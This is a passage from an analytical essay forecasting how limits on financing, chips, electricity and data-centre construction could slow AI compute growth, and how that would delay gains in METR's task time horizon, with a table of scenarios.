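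The hyperscalers' operating cash flow grows only about 23 per cent a year. Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for two more years, cash flow would cover only about half of the spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already dropped from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to early 2026. Companies are raising outside money to cover the gap. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*.

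Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that borrowing can fund the growth in AI compute for now, citing Anthropic as an example. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to absorb losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion went into five data centres, with similar support from Google. Anthropic's annual revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme, and was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

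This is good evidence that lenders won't stop the growth in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about 2030. Debt lets companies spend future revenue early, but they still have to earn it. Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom, so a slump across the industry would weaken their guarantees just when lenders needed them.

Companies may also slow down by choice. In 2026 Dario Amodei called for all leading developers to join a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea and that Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

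### Chips, electricity and construction

Money doesn't immediately turn into compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, but only 2.5-fold a year after that. This is roughly what the other trends imply:

1.7 (capital spending) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) = 2.5

Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

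Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens grows about 10-fold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can generate grows only 3- to 4-fold. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. For a company that rents its chips, that increase cancels about two thirds of a normal year's gain in price-performance. Spending and hardware are therefore not independent trends, because a rapid rise in spending on a limited supply of chips reduces what each dollar buys.

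Electricity is another constraint. AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the consumption of New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more with the same power, so OpenAI's compute grew faster, about 4-fold a year. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than before.

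A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, a developer's needs would grow nearly 30-fold during construction. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of only about 2.1-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than this, since a developer can spread a training run over several sites and other companies may build something larger. But a company that raises more money today can't add a new site of this size before late 2028.

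Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined the supply of power and chips and found that training runs of 2×10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute. Reaching that scale by the end of 2030 takes growth of about 3-fold a year, while growth of 5-fold a year would reach it in early 2029. The historical trend could therefore run into physical limits before 2030 even if the study was right.

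### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, although the world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown only 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Leading developers can outgrow the stock for a time by taking a larger share of it:

a developer's compute = world stock × its share

If the stock triples in a year and a developer's compute quadruples, its share rises by a third.

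At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s. The deal increased Anthropic's compute without adding any chips to the world's stock.

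In Epoch AI's illustration of how long this can last, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years. They could reach the limit sooner. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because the most recent chips make up most of the total. At that rate, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world after 3.4 years.

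AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* made a similar split in 2025. It projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's stock of compute accounts for a factor of about 10. Most of the remaining factor of 4 would have to come from the company holding a larger share of that stock, and this part of the growth can't continue once a few companies hold most of the chips.

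After that, leading developers can grow only as fast as the stock. Continued 4-fold annual growth would require capital spending to rise by a factor of 4/1.49, or 2.7, every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

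The slowdown can be gradual. Suppose the stock has just tripled and capital spending then stays flat. Each year's spending still buys 1.49 times as much computing as the previous year's, so if we ignore chips that wear out, the stock would grow about 2-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, works out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows the same research-effort equation as before, with λ for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The forecast's most important assumption is that the only input to this research is compute for experiments. If that compute grows steadily, efficiency settles at λ/β times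 its growth rate. If compute for training and experiments grow together, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. A forecaster who treats algorithms as a separate trend would expect a smaller effect, because algorithmic progress would continue at its old pace.

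The formula requires γ to stay constant. To check this, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and the slope gave an elasticity of 0.454. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured on METR's tasks. The results are consistent with the theory, but two families are too few to establish it.

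The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. It assumes that operations per dollar will keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Models would then have a 50 per cent chance of completing month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. Reaching 80 per cent reliability on such tasks would come seven years later than on the simple trend.

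A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend put at the start of 2029 comes one year late, and one that it put at the start of 2032 comes four years late. Milestones that require high reliability are also delayed more, because models reach them later. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and the forecast for week-long tasks slips by seven years instead of two.

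Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. With published estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But AI systems also do some of the research now, and the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. OpenAI's spending projection is also uncertain. It dates from 2025, and analysts raised their estimate of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending by half in six months.

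### What the data from 2026 show

Nobody can test the delays yet, because growth in OpenAI's compute is not projected to slow until around 2028. We can already test whether the horizon and compute have kept growing in proportion. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 131 days for models since 2023, so the horizon's growth rate has risen by half. If compute alone set the pace, its growth rate should have risen by about as much, but OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025, with no sign of such an increase.

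METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. This may not contradict the model, which also counts compute used for experiments. Anthropic's total compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, much faster than its usual 4-fold yearly growth. Some of the extra compute may have gone into experiments, but much of it probably served new customers. Without a breakdown of the spending, we can't tell whether the acceleration supports the model or counts against it.

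The horizon measurements have also become too imprecise to be much help. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Going from 5 hours to 66 takes 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months at the recent pace, so a year of faster or slower progress could go undetected.

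Evidence from real work points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data on research tasks and finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and these tasks differ from METR's. On balance, the 2026 data are weak evidence against the idea that compute alone determines the pace of progress, and are little help in estimating how severe a real slowdown would be.

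### A simpler calculation

The combined trends give a rough version of the same forecast. Suppose the time horizon grows 8-fold a year, as it did for models released in 2024 and 2025, while effective compute grows 15.6-fold. The elasticity of the horizon to effective compute is then

log 8 / log 15.6 = 0.76

If spending stops growing and algorithms are unaffected, effective compute grows by 1.49 × 3, or 4.5-fold a year, and the horizon grows by

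4.5^0.76 = 3.1-fold a year

The doubling time would rise from four months to 7.3, close to METR's original trend. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and the gains that depend on scale would shrink. If algorithmic progress produced half as many doublings per year, its yearly factor would fall from 3 to √3, or about 1.73.

The table adds a milder case, in which spending grows 1.7-fold a year, as the hyperscalers' capital expenditure does, and a harsher one, in which algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to rise from 16 hours to 167 hours, or a month of work.

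| Case | Effective compute, factor a year | Horizon, factor a year | Doubling time | From 16 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 15.6 | 8 | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| Spending grows 1.7-fold | 7.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 months | 1.5 years |
| Spending flat, algorithms unaffected | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 months | 2.1 years |
| Spending flat, half of algorithmic progress lost | 2.6 | 2.0 | 11.6 months | 3.3 years |
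| Spending flat, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.9 | 1.65 | 17 months | 4.7 years |

Flat spending alone roughly doubles the wait until AI can do month-long tasks. Depending on what happens to algorithms, the wait can more than double again, but progress continues in all of these cases.

The elasticity of 0.76 depends on the assumption that algorithms improve 3-fold a year. With the 0.454 measured in the Llama and Qwen families, an 8-fold rise in the horizon would require effective compute to grow about 97-fold a year. For that, algorithms would have to improve about 19-fold a year, which is high but within Anson Ho's range of 2 to 50. If spending then stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen only from 4 months to 5.5. So a forecaster who thinks algorithms have been improving quickly should worry less about a spending slowdown, unless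 that improvement depends on growing compute.

### New sources of growth

These calculations assume that nothing replaces the lost growth. Chipmakers found replacements when Dennard scaling ended, and AI developers have too, more than once. When OpenAI's models stopped improving quickly at predicting text, the company got large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, though larger initial runs still help.

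Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity, measured in operations per second, grew only 2.6-fold. Running an agent also depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, so a forecast based only on operations per second would have underestimated this growth by a factor of about 1.8.

It is hard to tell a lasting trend from a one-time gain. On a logarithmic chart, a one-time gain shifts the line up but leaves its slope unchanged, while a lasting trend makes the line steeper. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a step up and a steeper slope. By November 2026 the steeper slope had continued for about two years, longer than a single step would explain.

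A one-time gain that developers spread over several years looks like a steeper trend. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started from a small share of training compute, but a company can raise that share from 1 to 50 per cent only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. Similarly, a developer that already holds most of the world's chips can grow only as fast as the world's stock of them. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts on this basis that growth in the time horizon will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR has too little data for 2026 to check the prediction, though the capability index had shown no slowdown by November.

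Longer reasoning faces a similar limit because every extra token needs chip time, and demand for tokens is already growing faster than supply. If companies can serve 3 to 4 times as many tokens each year and the number of questions also triples, the average answer can hardly get longer. A few customers can still pay for very long answers, so record scores on difficult benchmarks could keep rising after ordinary users stop seeing much improvement.

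Both of these newer methods therefore use compute rather than replace it. They could make up for weaker returns to pretraining, but a slowdown in the supply of compute would limit them as well as pretraining. Better training data, algorithms that work at a fixed scale, and research done by AI systems are more promising replacements, although each needs some compute.

A one-time gain still brings later milestones forward. If effective compute is growing 15.6-fold a year, a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, like that of the first reasoning models on some benchmarks, brings them forward by about ten months. If spending is flat and effective compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, the same gain brings them forward by about a year and a half. If developers found one such gain every two years, the gains would multiply effective compute by an average of 3.2 a year, almost as much as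 spending does now. But nobody can forecast when the next one will come, so a forecast that includes this growth assumes that discoveries will continue at that rate.
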